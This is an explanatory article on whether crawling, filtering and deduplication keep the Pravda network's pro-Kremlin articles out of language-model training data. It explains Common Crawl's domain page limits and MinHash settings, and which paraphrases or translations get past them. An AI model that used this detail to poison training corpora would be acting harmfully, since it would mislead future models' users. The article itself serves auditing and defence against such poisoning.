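# Does the filtering of training data remove mass-published propaganda?

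## How web pages become training data, and what the Pravda network publishes

A language model learns from text, most of which comes from the public web. Developers take pages collected by automated programs, discard most of them, and train the model to predict the rest one token at a time (a token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of a word in English). Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to get text into a future model's training data, and many observers think the Pravda network does this on purpose. The network, also called Portal Kombat, is a group of automated sites that repost thousands of pro-Kremlin articles a day in dozens of languages. Very few people read them. The network has no link to the Russian newspapers named Pravda.

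Whether the effort succeeds depends on how much of this text remains after web pages are processed into training data, and on how much of it a model must be trained on before its answers on, say, the war in Ukraine begin to change.

### The path of one page

A templated article is a page produced automatically by copying, translating or lightly rewording an existing text. An example on the network's German site is a Russian Telegram post about the German economy, machine-translated and placed in the site's fixed layout.

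First, a crawler, a program that moves from link to link, fetches the page. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive released in periodic snapshots, each containing the pages fetched in one crawling period. One snapshot holds roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site. Text extraction then removes menus, scripts and advertisements, leaving the running text. An address filter removes the page if its domain is on the developer's domain blocklist, a list of web addresses excluded regardless of content. Language detection labels the page as German, or drops it if the program cannot identify a language.

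Rule-based filters then measure surface features, such as the number of words or the share of repeated lines, and remove pages outside set limits. A small model called a quality classifier scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble text the developer has chosen as good, and low-scoring pages are removed. Deduplication looks for documents that share most of their wording and keeps one from each group. The result is a filtered corpus, such as C4 or FineWeb. Finally, the developer combines corpora and gives each source or language a mixture weight, which is its share of the training. German web text, for example, may make up a larger or smaller share of the training than of the collected text.

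The order of these steps varies, and not every developer uses all of them. Only the blocklist depends on who published a page, and no step checks whether a claim is true. Whether the German page is kept depends on its wording, its length, its similarity to other pages and the reputation of its web address.

### Five sites, then ninety-seven

The French state agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites on shared infrastructure, in three groups. The oldest group has 147 sites named after Russian and Ukrainian places, the first of which dates from 2013. Another 41, created between April and December 2022, are aimed at Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. The last five, which carry the name "Pravda", began publishing in June 2023 for readers in France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries,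 and Britain and the United States.

The network kept growing after it was exposed. Within weeks, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024) confirmed a significant expansion inside the EU. By June 2024 the five original domains had become 59 domains and subdomains. By February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, had counted 182, which led to 97 distinct sites. The newer sites address countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America, and some address a language, an organisation such as NATO, or a single head of state. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) documents that the network was still relaying Russian media under EU sanctions in early 2026.

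These sites republish material from elsewhere and produce no journalism of their own. VIGINUM found three kinds of source: social media accounts of Russian or pro-Russian actors, mainly Telegram channels; Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti; and the official websites of local institutions. The network appears to run without human editors, and DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports the same impression. Machine translation has left obvious errors in the text. A French article copied from TASS called Catherine Colonna, then foreign minister, "the Column", and the American Sunlight Project found BRICS spelled "BRIKS", as in Russian, on many of the sites.

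The Pravda network republishes many posts from Telegram. The Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es followed 25 channels and found a third of their posts on the network's Spanish sites (*A third of their content ends up on Pravda*, 2025). One channel, with about 25,000 subscribers, was the source of more than 9,000 Pravda posts between November 2024 and May 2025.

Nearly every templated article has an original elsewhere, such as on Telegram, TASS or RT, so a developer who blocks every Pravda address may still train on the TASS report that the network copied. The network also repeats articles across its own sites. Many sites now offer an English version, and when the American Sunlight Project's researchers switched to it, they often found identical articles on sites for different countries, such as North Korea and Syria.

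### How many articles

Most press reports give the Pravda network's output as 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure is an estimate from a 2025 sample, published in the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The researchers drew ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in a 48-hour period in January or February 2025. The counts ranged from 3 articles (Guinea-Bissau) to 1,112 (the Serbian-language site), with a mean of 213.4. Multiplying the mean by 97 sites gives about 20,700 articles per 48 hours, or 3.8 million a year. The report gives 20,273, which is the product for 95 sites, and "more than 3.6 million" a year. This error is small compared with the uncertainty from sampling only ten sites.

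The Serbian site alone supplied over half of the articles in that sample. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites, which probably had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The site for the United States, for example, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The researchers therefore think their estimate is too low, and they repeat this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project's own announcement gave the figure as "at least 3 million". Within days, the yearly rate was being reported as a total for the previous year, for example in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

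DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, run a dashboard that logs the network's articles. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* gives a running total of more than 3.7 million, of which 376,700 were for Germany. That total is hard to reconcile with 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, unless the dashboard misses many (it does leave out the older sites for Ukrainian cities). The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a few million a year."

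In 2026 Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German edition. According to the Czech portal volny.centrum.cz, which reports her findings, the edition has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, and 80 per cent of its sources are Telegram channels, some belonging to Russian state media and others to obscure accounts. The total is plausible because Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, took a figure of over 642,000 for Germany from the dashboard, well above the number at its launch. The Czech portal also reports an average of 100 articles a day in June 2026, whereas 800,000 in three years works out at about 730 a day. Either the German site has slowed down sharply or the June figure is wrong, so that figure is not yet reliable enough to use.

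One of the obscure accounts Bews mentions is called "Lame Duck". Şimşek (2026), in *Russia's AI disinformation campaign linked to Israel-based think tank*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian-origin accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts for several Telegram channels, including one named Lahme Ente, German for lame duck. The name suggests but does not prove that this is the same channel. If it is, ChatGPT wrote some of the text that the Pravda network publishes and that future models could be trained on.

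### The "LLM grooming" claim

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for deliberately placing large amounts of text where it will enter large language models (LLMs). The project argues that the Pravda sites are probably meant for machines, because they serve people so badly. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, with an average stay of 29 seconds. Of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' home pages, half had eight subscribers or fewer. An operator who wanted human readers would presumably fix some of this. The project also notes that the first Pravda domain dates from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

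They conclude only that the network "may" be engaged in grooming, and they give two other motives that could operate alongside it. Publishing so much material makes people, news sites and Wikipedia editors more likely to come across it, and people tend to believe a claim more readily when they have seen it several times or from several sources. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is not publicly known whether developers remove the kind of duplicates the network produces, although the whole strategy would depend on this.

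The timing is the weakest part of the case. VIGINUM's report shows that the same administrators' older sites copied the same kinds of source. Of these older sites, 41 opened in 2022, most if not all before ChatGPT had made chatbots a worthwhile target. The Pravda sites seem to extend an existing method to new countries. Their poor usability and tiny audiences are better evidence, but they are equally consistent with a network built for search engines. VIGINUM found signs of search optimisation, with the French site ranking first on Google for narrow, topical queries. Yevgeny Shevchenko, whom volny.centrum.cz names as founder and operator, made his career in web development and search optimisation. The EU sanctioned him in July 2025.

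Other Russian operators have left clearer evidence that they intend to influence chatbots. Leaked papers of the Social Design Agency, a firm that works for the Russian presidential administration, describe a German-language imitation of Wikipedia with over 200,000 pages and some 500 hand-edited articles to follow each month. According to Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, the pages were meant to train platforms such as ChatGPT. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026), a short report on the same leak, describes a different mechanism, in which the platforms draw on the false material when they answer. In November 2026 a further leak exposed John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who lives in Russia. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, describes his financiers and the extent of his work for the Russian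 side, and Wannenmacher (2026), in *Dougan-Leak*, describes his plans for pro-Russian content and AI. So some Russian propagandists do want to influence chatbots. That the Pravda network shares this aim remains a reasonable inference from its design. DFRLab, in its audit of Common Crawl, goes further and calls the intention "almost certain".

### Absorbed in training or looked up while answering

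In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and seven cited Pravda articles, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. Much of the coverage took this as proof that the propaganda had entered training data. Meduza's headline (2025) was about flooded training data, although NewsGuard's phrase was "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the content is "incorporated into the training data" of major chatbots and then gives NewsGuard's results.

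Text can reach a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. In training, the developer runs the filtered corpus through the model once or a few times before release, and each passage slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called weights. In retrieval, the finished chatbot queries a search engine while answering and uses the text of a handful of pages to write its reply, which leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can immediately stop all further retrieval from a bad site by blocking its address, as DFRLab points out, but text that has shaped the weights is much harder to remove.

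A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has found it through a search engine, so the citation doesn't show whether the model was trained on Pravda text. For example, the knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Connected to a search engine, the model could still cite a Pravda article from 2026, which cannot have been in its training data. A model trained on thousands of Pravda articles might also cite none of them, because training leaves no dependable record of which page a sentence came from. This applies to NewsGuard's seven chatbots, to the 2 in 30 queries in which chatbots named Pravda as a source in NDR's test, and to later reports such as Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

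A false claim that a model repeats without a citation is slightly more informative, since it may come from the model's weights. But the same claim has usually also appeared on Telegram, at TASS or RT, and in the fact-checks that refute it, so the answer alone is not enough to determine which source the model learned it from.

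## Crawl records: how much of the propaganda is collected

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that filters can only work on pages a crawler has fetched, and that no later step can recover a page the crawler skipped. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of the archive of pages collected by Common Crawl. Anyone can search the archive's public index by web address and count the Pravda pages in it.

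### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web. Common Crawl reports that its September 2026 crawl holds 2.17 billion pages. The crawler picks pages from a much larger database of addresses (about 25 billion in August 2023), and the web is larger still. The crawler finds new addresses for the database by following links on the pages it fetches and by reading sitemaps, which are files in which a site lists its own pages.

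The number of pages Common Crawl takes from a site depends mostly on links from other sites. Sebastian Nagel, the project's main crawl engineer, explained on its mailing list, in reply to Allison (2024), *URL seeds?*, that the crawl is a stratified sample. Each registered domain, such as news-pravda.com with all its subdomains, is one stratum, and the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, a link-based measure, determines how many pages the crawler takes from it.

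Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain is to the rest of the web. It is a sum over all other domains, each of which contributes 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it to the domain being measured. A domain that links directly contributes 1, a domain two links away contributes 1/2, and a domain with no path contributes nothing.

Suppose 20 million domains can reach a large newspaper in three links. If the newspaper links to a small site, those domains can reach the small site in four links, which adds 20 million × 1/4 = 5 million to its score. If the 97 Pravda sites all link to one another but no other site links to them, each scores only 96. Cross-linking alone therefore adds very little to a score, and Common Crawl chose this measure over others because it is more resistant to spam. But a single link from a well-connected site can raise a domain's score by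 millions, whatever the reason for the link. A news report that links to a Pravda article to debunk it can raise the domain's score as much as a link from a supporter.

The rank then sets a page limit. Nagel's lecture slides, *Common Crawl* (2023), give the limits for 2022. The highest-ranked domains could contribute up to 35 million pages, with at most 150,000 from any one host (a full address such as en.wikipedia.org). *ClueWeb22* (2022), a paper on another large collection of web pages, gives 25 million for the top domains and the same limit per host. Domains ranked below 64 million, or new to the crawler, could contribute only 1,000 pages, from at most six subdomains. The limit falls on a logarithmic scale between these extremes. In October 2024 Nagel wrote that the approach was unchanged apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds.

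Under these limits, the crawl collects only a small share of a site that has many pages and few inbound links. The American Sunlight Project counted 3,474 new articles in 48 hours on the network's site for the United States. At that rate a site publishes 1,000 articles in about 14 hours, so the crawl would miss nearly all of a month's output from a domain in the lowest tier, and publishing twice as much would not increase the number of articles collected. The limit on subdomains also matters, because the network runs some of its editions as subdomains. The crawler's pause of at least five seconds between requests to one host is not a real obstacle, since it still allows about 240,000 requests over a 14-day crawl.

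Within a domain, the crawler favours addresses with high link scores and addresses it has never fetched or has not fetched recently. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* simply calls the result a randomly selected subset of the site.

Site owners have some influence through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Common Crawl obeys it, so an owner can block the crawler, as the New York Times does. An owner who wants to be crawled can link to a sitemap in the same file. This makes pages easier to find but doesn't raise the domain's limit, and the crawler only sometimes reads the sitemaps of low-ranked domains.

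None of these steps involves judging the text. Baack reports that Common Crawl deliberately leaves in hate speech because some researchers want to study it. Its staff intervene by hand only against spam, mainly because clusters of linked spam sites can trap the crawler. The automatic check for such clusters looks for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. The worst case in Nagel's list had nearly a million subdomains. The American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains and subdomains for the whole Pravda network, so the check is unlikely to flag it.

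Link rank is also a weak guide to quality. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Fetching from the most central hosts first yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order, depending on which of ten classifiers scored the pages. Ostendorff also examined 5.7 million hosts in Common Crawl's actual crawl of early 2024. How fully a host was covered had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the share of its pages that passed a quality filter. The good pages that the crawl missed seem to come disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The crawler therefore often samples serious news thinly, as it does Pravda.

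### From 37 pages to 40,000

The most detailed count of Pravda pages in Common Crawl comes from DFRLab's April 2026 audit. In November 2024, the entire archive contained 37 articles from news-pravda.com, the network's English-language site, which had been adding pages since 2023. By November 2025, it contained about 40,000. The site's own sitemap grew much faster over the same period, so Common Crawl was collecting more pages but falling further behind the site's output.

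DFRLab gives two reasons for the increase. The site's robots.txt and sitemap make its pages easy to find, and the domain probably became more valuable to the crawler. The second reason fits the page limits. If the limits of 2022 still applied, a domain in the lowest tier could contribute at most about 12,000 pages in twelve monthly crawls. The English site contributed more than three times that, so it must have risen out of the lowest tier, presumably because better-connected sites had begun to link to it. DFRLab doesn't report the site's rank, but Common Crawl publishes its domain rankings, so researchers could check whether the site rose by tracing its rank through 2024 and 2025.

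It is also unclear whether the 40,000 are different articles. The index has an entry for each capture, so an article fetched in three crawls appears three times, and DFRLab does not say whether it removed such repeats. They are very common across crawls but rare within a single crawl, where Nagel, answering Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, put them at about 0.5 per cent. According to Common Crawl, only 660.5 million of the 2.19 billion pages in the April 2026 crawl had addresses that were new to the archive. By early 2023 the archive held 240 billion captures of 70 billion addresses, an average of 3.4 captures per address.

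If the English Pravda site had the same ratio, 40,000 captures would come to about 12,000 articles. That is probably too low, because old sites have had many years to accumulate repeats, while nearly all the Pravda captures date from a single year. Random draws from a very large site also rarely hit the same page twice. For example, 40,000 draws from a site with 600,000 pages would reach about 38,700 different pages. However, the crawler's draws aren't fully random, and it can return to some pages repeatedly. DFRLab found at least 17 captures from 2023 of one article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The number of different Pravda articles is therefore between 12,000 and 40,000, and more likely near the top of that range.

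DFRLab does not say how many articles the sitemap lists, so the share collected can only be estimated roughly from other editions. At the rate the American Sunlight Project measured, the United States site would publish about 630,000 articles a year. Counts for the German edition range from 376,700 to more than 800,000, depending on the source and date. If the English site had published between 400,000 and 800,000 articles by November 2025, Common Crawl had collected between 5 and 10 per cent of them, or less if many of the collected pages are repeats. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but it agrees with DFRLab's observation that the sitemap far outgrew the archive.

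DFRLab calls 40,000 pages "paltry" next to the billions in the archive, but expects them to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count can't support that prediction because the pages haven't been filtered yet.

### The same propaganda at its sources

No later count of the network's pages seems to be public, but Common Crawl's own statistics allow a partial check. For its December 2025 crawl, Common Crawl lists the 500 registered domains with the most captures. The domain news-pravda.com does not appear among those with more than about 93,000 pages. Several official Russian and Chinese sites do:

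| Domain | Pages in the December 2025 crawl |
|---|---|
| kremlin.ru (Russian president) | 158,407 |
| chinadaily.com.cn (China Daily) | 130,304 |
| ria.ru (RIA Novosti) | 101,294 |
| people.com.cn (People's Daily) | 98,494 |

RIA Novosti is one of the agencies whose reports the Pravda network copies. In this one crawl, Common Crawl fetched about two and a half times as many pages from RIA Novosti as it had collected in total from the English Pravda site by the month before. Most of RIA Novosti's pages are in Russian, so we can infer little about English text from this comparison. Still, the archive would hold a great deal of Russian state news even without the Pravda network.

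The network may matter more for text that starts on Telegram than for copied agency reports, because the Pravda page may be the only version that Common Crawl collects. According to Nagel, Common Crawl misses significant parts of the web, including social media. When a Pravda site copies a Telegram post onto an ordinary web page, the crawler can fetch it. By Bews's count, Telegram channels make up 80 per cent of the German edition's sources.

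Any new count has to exclude unrelated sites with similar names. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi began by searching Common Crawl for every address containing "pravda". Such a search also returns pravda.sk, an unrelated Slovak newspaper's site, which had 153,567 pages in the December 2025 crawl. That is nearly four times DFRLab's total for the English Pravda site.

Better data for this kind of work already exists. Hagar and Bandy (2025), in *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, released page statistics by domain for 96 snapshots, but the dataset was published in June 2025, so it misses at least the second half of the year in which the English Pravda site grew. Common Crawl is also testing a new version of its Host Index, which shows how many pages of a site the crawler has fetched and still counts as fresh. That would help to separate different pages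 from repeat captures, but it wouldn't show the share of a site's whole output, because the crawler can only count addresses it has found. Ostendorff's finding that Common Crawl has fetched nearly all the known addresses of most hosts has the same limitation, since a host can score close to 100 per cent even if the crawler hasn't found most of its pages.

### How site design affects capture

Common Crawl's crawler downloads the HTML file that a server sends and does not run the scripts in it. On a conventional site, that file already contains the article text, but on a single-page application it contains little more than the page's basic structure, and the browser has to run a JavaScript program to fetch and insert the text. The crawler therefore does not collect the article text from single-page applications, even though human visitors see no difference.

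Common Crawl has indexed many websites run by Glassbridge, the name Google's threat researchers gave in 2024 to a group of connected Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under new names. However, the archive seems to contain little of the sites' article text, because they load articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. DFRLab found no article text in the handful of stored pages it checked. That is a small sample, but every page built on the same template would have the same problem.

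The same domains also carry paid press releases, whose text is part of the HTML, so Common Crawl captured them in full. One, from the state broadcaster CGTN, advertised a documentary on the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War and came out around the time of President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. Some Chinese state messaging from Glassbridge domains therefore reached the archive, although the operation's news articles did not.

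The operators of Glassbridge could easily fix this by having their server send finished pages. They haven't, which suggests that they weren't designing for training crawlers, at least when they built the sites. The Pravda sites, by contrast, serve readable HTML and have a robots.txt file that points crawlers to a sitemap. Routine search optimisation would produce the same setup, so it doesn't show what the operators intended.

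A site can get into Common Crawl's archive without publishing as much as the Pravda network. "Reliable Russian News", a news site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, which is best known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers, accumulated nearly 10,000 archived pages during 2023. The English Pravda site had 37 by November 2024, after more than a year online. The number of articles published probably does not explain this difference.

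Doppelgänger also shows why we can't assume that archived pages became training data. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the openings of articles from "Reliable Russian News", the model did not reproduce the rest. Meta removes duplicates, filters pages and scores their quality before training, and the archive's index does not record which pages any developer kept.

### Other editions and other crawlers

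DFRLab's rising count covers one language edition of a network with 97 sites. The other editions have their own addresses and inbound links, so multiplying 40,000 by 97 would not give a reliable total. Many of them may still be in the lowest tier or missing from some crawls. Paris and colleagues modelled Common Crawl's releases from 2020 to 2025 and found that a single uniform population of domains did not fit the data. A model with a stable core that appears in every crawl and an outer group that comes and goes fit better. A Pravda edition with few inbound links would most likely belong to the outer group, so its absence from one crawl would not mean that the archive had none of its pages.

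Propaganda can take up a larger share of the crawled text in small languages. The page limit depends on a domain's rank, not its language, so a Finnish edition can contribute as many pages as an English edition of the same rank. But in 2022 English made up 46.6 per cent of Common Crawl's pages and Finnish 0.4 per cent, so the same 1,000 articles would make up over a hundred times as large a share of the Finnish text as of the English. DFRLab also expects the effect on models to be clearer outside English, but it has not published comparable counts for other editions.

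The crawler's settings may lead it to collect more of the network's text in English. It runs from a data centre in the United States and requests English pages first, and many Pravda sites now offer an English version. If those sites serve that version automatically, the archive will contain English versions of editions meant for other countries, though nobody appears to have checked this.

Common Crawl also runs a news crawl, which continuously follows news feeds and sitemaps and might collect more of a prolific news site than the monthly crawl does. The news crawl has probably had little influence so far, since Baack found that only one of the 47 models had used it.

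A bigger unknown is what large developers collect for themselves. Many run their own crawlers and don't publish lists of the pages they fetch, and their selection could differ a great deal from Common Crawl's. *ClueWeb22* offers a rare comparison because it draws on a commercial search engine's crawl. One of its sets, with 2 billion pages, averages 44 pages per domain, against 83 in Common Crawl's July 2022 release, and few pages appear in both. The search engine also uses more than links to estimate a page's importance. A developer with a similar crawler might hold far fewer Pravda pages than Common Crawl, or far more if the crawler follows sitemaps without strict limits per domain.

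## Deduplication: which copies it removes and which it keeps

Almost everything the Pravda network publishes also appears elsewhere, so deduplication is the step most likely to remove its pages. Commercial developers rarely disclose how they deduplicate, but open-corpus developers publish their settings, so we can calculate which copies their programs would detect.

Developers deduplicate because repeated text wastes training time and makes a model more likely to memorise passages. Nobody designed these methods to stop propaganda.

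### Exact copies and repeated lines

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, which is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. A program computes the number for every page and keeps one page per number, which takes little enough computation to run on a whole archive. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied exact hashing to English pages from twelve years of Common Crawl and reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that exact hashing removed 66 per cent of the documents for the open language model of that name. Many of these duplicates must be the same page captured again in a later snapshot.

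Exact hashing misses copies that differ by even one character. On a Pravda page, a date or a line naming the source Telegram channel would be enough to make two copies differ, if text extraction leaves it in. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) reports that exact matching removed 1 per cent of articles in the non-English Wikipedias, some of which consist mostly of templated articles written by bots, whereas near-duplicate removal affected 28 per cent.

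Some corpora remove duplicates by comparing smaller pieces of text. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), OSCAR removes repeated lines, C4 removes repeated runs of three lines, and CC-100 removes repeated paragraphs. A copied article then loses the passages that appear elsewhere but keeps any new text, such as a rewritten headline. A paragraph with one altered word also counts as new and stays in full.

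Some corpora are deduplicated only by exact matching. The Urdu corpus described in *DunbaaBERT* (2026) has one document per line, and its developers removed only identical lines. They deliberately kept near-duplicates because they feared that removing them would make the text too uniform. If a templated article appeared with a different date on each site, every collected copy would remain in the corpus.

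### How MinHash finds near-copies

Most large corpora are now deduplicated with MinHash, which estimates how much wording two documents share. FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English corpus from Hugging Face, is a convenient example because Penedo and colleagues published all its settings.

The program first breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words, called 5-grams. A 300-word article has 296 of them. The Jaccard similarity of two pages, s, is the number of distinct 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams that occur in either page. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no 5-gram in common.

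Computing s directly for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the program makes a short signature for each page. It runs every 5-gram on the page through a hash function and keeps only the smallest number. Each 5-gram that occurs in either of two pages is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the pages have the same minimum only if they share the 5-gram that produces it. The chance that their minimums match is therefore exactly s. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions, so each page's signature has 112 numbers.

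The program then cuts the signature into b bands of r numbers each. In FineWeb, b is 14 and r is 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band, so the program only has to look up which pages have identical bands. The chance of agreement in a given band is sʳ, the chance of no agreement in any band is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, and the chance of a match is therefore

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

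FineWeb's settings match 99.96 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.9, 77 per cent at 0.75, 56 per cent at 0.7, and 5 per cent at 0.5.

*From Zero to Hero* (2026) applied the same 14 bands of 8 to 5.8 million Armenian documents and removed 22.4 per cent of them, then ran a second program with the same bands but a different way of splitting the text. The groups of duplicates that both programs found had a median similarity of 0.79, while those that only one found had a median of 0.62. Between these values, whether a near-copy is removed depends partly on chance.

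### Four versions of one story

Suppose a Russian agency publishes a 300-word report in English, and a second version appears elsewhere. The table shows how similar the two versions are and the chance that FineWeb's settings would match them, calculated from the formula above.

| Second version | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repost | 1.00 | 100% |
| Same text, but each site adds 30 words of its own | 0.83 | 97% |
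| 15 consecutive words replaced | 0.88 | 99.8% |
| 15 words replaced, evenly spread | 0.60 | 20% |
| 30 words replaced, evenly spread | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Translation | about 0 | about 0% |

If a deduplication program compares a verbatim repost with its original, it never keeps both. Much of the network's material consists of verbatim reposts. Aksyonova describes software that copies the text and photographs of each new RT article to a clone site as soon as the article appears.

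Deduplication also usually catches the same text in another site's template. Text extraction removes most of the menus and notices, and the few words that remain have little effect on the similarity between copies of a report of this length. They have much more effect on short texts, such as the Telegram posts that make up many of the network's sources. If the original has 100 words and each site adds 30 of its own, the similarity falls to 0.62 and the chance of a match falls to 25 per cent.

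Whether deduplication catches a paraphrase depends more on where the changed words are than on how many there are. Each changed word alters all five of the 5-grams that contain it. Fifteen changed words in a row alter only 19 of the 296 5-grams, because the affected 5-grams overlap, but fifteen spread evenly through the text alter 75. Replacing one word in twenty, evenly spread, therefore gets a copy past the comparison four times out of five, and a thorough rewrite by a language model would change far more words. Other settings can miss even more copies. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, uses 450 bands of 20, which would catch the copy with 15 evenly spread changes less than 2 per cent of the time. The French corpus in *Gaperon* (2025) uses sequences of 13 words, so a single changed word can alter 13 of them.

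A translation shares almost no five-word sequences with its original, and the two are usually not compared anyway, because FineWeb contains only English and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2, deduplicates each language separately. If the same program translated a Russian post into the same language for two Pravda sites, the results should be identical, as they seem to have been on the English versions of the North Korean and Syrian sites. If two different programs translated it, the results would resemble paraphrases, and deduplication could keep both.

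Some copies appear to have survived deduplication in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that an AI agent auditing the data found hundreds of apparently hijacked domains carrying health articles machine-translated from Russian. The same articles recur almost word for word on dozens of these domains. FineWeb2 compares all Slovak pages with each other, so deduplication should have removed true near-copies. Perhaps the sites add enough text of their own to bring the similarity below the threshold, or the copies differ more than they appear to. The audit lists the finding only as a candidate, so it needs confirmation.

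### Chains of matches

When a page has many copies, MinHash removes more of them than the chance of any two matching would suggest, because the program joins matches into clusters. If page A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one page from each cluster.

If the 100-word Telegram post from the earlier example were copied to 97 sites that each added 30 words of their own, any two copies would have only a 25 per cent chance of matching, so two copies on their own would both be kept three times out of four. But all the copies share 96 of their 126 5-grams. If the eight numbers in one of a copy's bands all come from those shared 5-grams, the copy will match every other copy for which the same is true of that band, and with 97 copies there will nearly always be some. The chance that this happens in at least one of the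 14 bands is 1 − (1 − (96/126)⁸)¹⁴, or about 81 per cent. About 80 of the 97 copies would therefore join the cluster and all but one of those would be removed, leaving roughly 20 pages. The Pravda sites use a common layout, so in any one language their copies are probably more alike than in this example and fewer would remain.

Mass copying is therefore partly self-defeating at this step, because each additional copy is one more page that the others can match. This works only if the program compares all the copies with each other. *Olmo 3* describes splitting 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and running MinHash on each part separately, which removed just under a quarter of the documents. Near-copies in different parts were never compared. If documents were assigned to parts at random, 97 near-copies of one article would end up in about 30 parts, and about 30 copies would survive.

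Which copy is kept makes no difference to what a model learns from the text, but it does affect how a domain blocklist works. FineWeb picks one at random, so if a TASS report is in a cluster with 20 Pravda copies, the surviving page will most likely have a Pravda address. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that keeps the most recently crawled copy, which would tend to favour reposts over originals. A developer who blocks Pravda addresses before deduplication keeps the TASS version, whereas one who blocks them afterwards may lose the text altogether.

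### Within one snapshot or across all of them

FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots and deduplicates each one separately. A page captured in five snapshots can therefore appear five times, and copies of an article on different sites can all remain if they were captured in different snapshots. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, count 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora. Deduplicating across the whole collection would reduce that to 58 million.

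Penedo and colleagues tried deduplicating across all snapshots, expecting it to work better. They worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, removing pages that matched any already processed. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90 per cent of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained across all snapshots. The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion of those tokens. It scored barely higher on standard benchmarks than a model trained on the data before deduplication, and well below one trained on RefinedWeb.

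To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and another on text that had been removed, after deduplicating that text within the snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. When they inspected the data, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the surviving text. Good pages tend to stay online for years, so later snapshots contain them too and deduplication deletes the older captures, while a junk page that appeared once has no duplicate and stays.

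Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb's scores. Penedo and colleagues also tried four lighter ways of removing the remaining duplicates across snapshots. One kept a single copy per web address, and the other three removed repeated lines in different ways. All four led to worse models, and they deleted between 71.5 and 85 per cent of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

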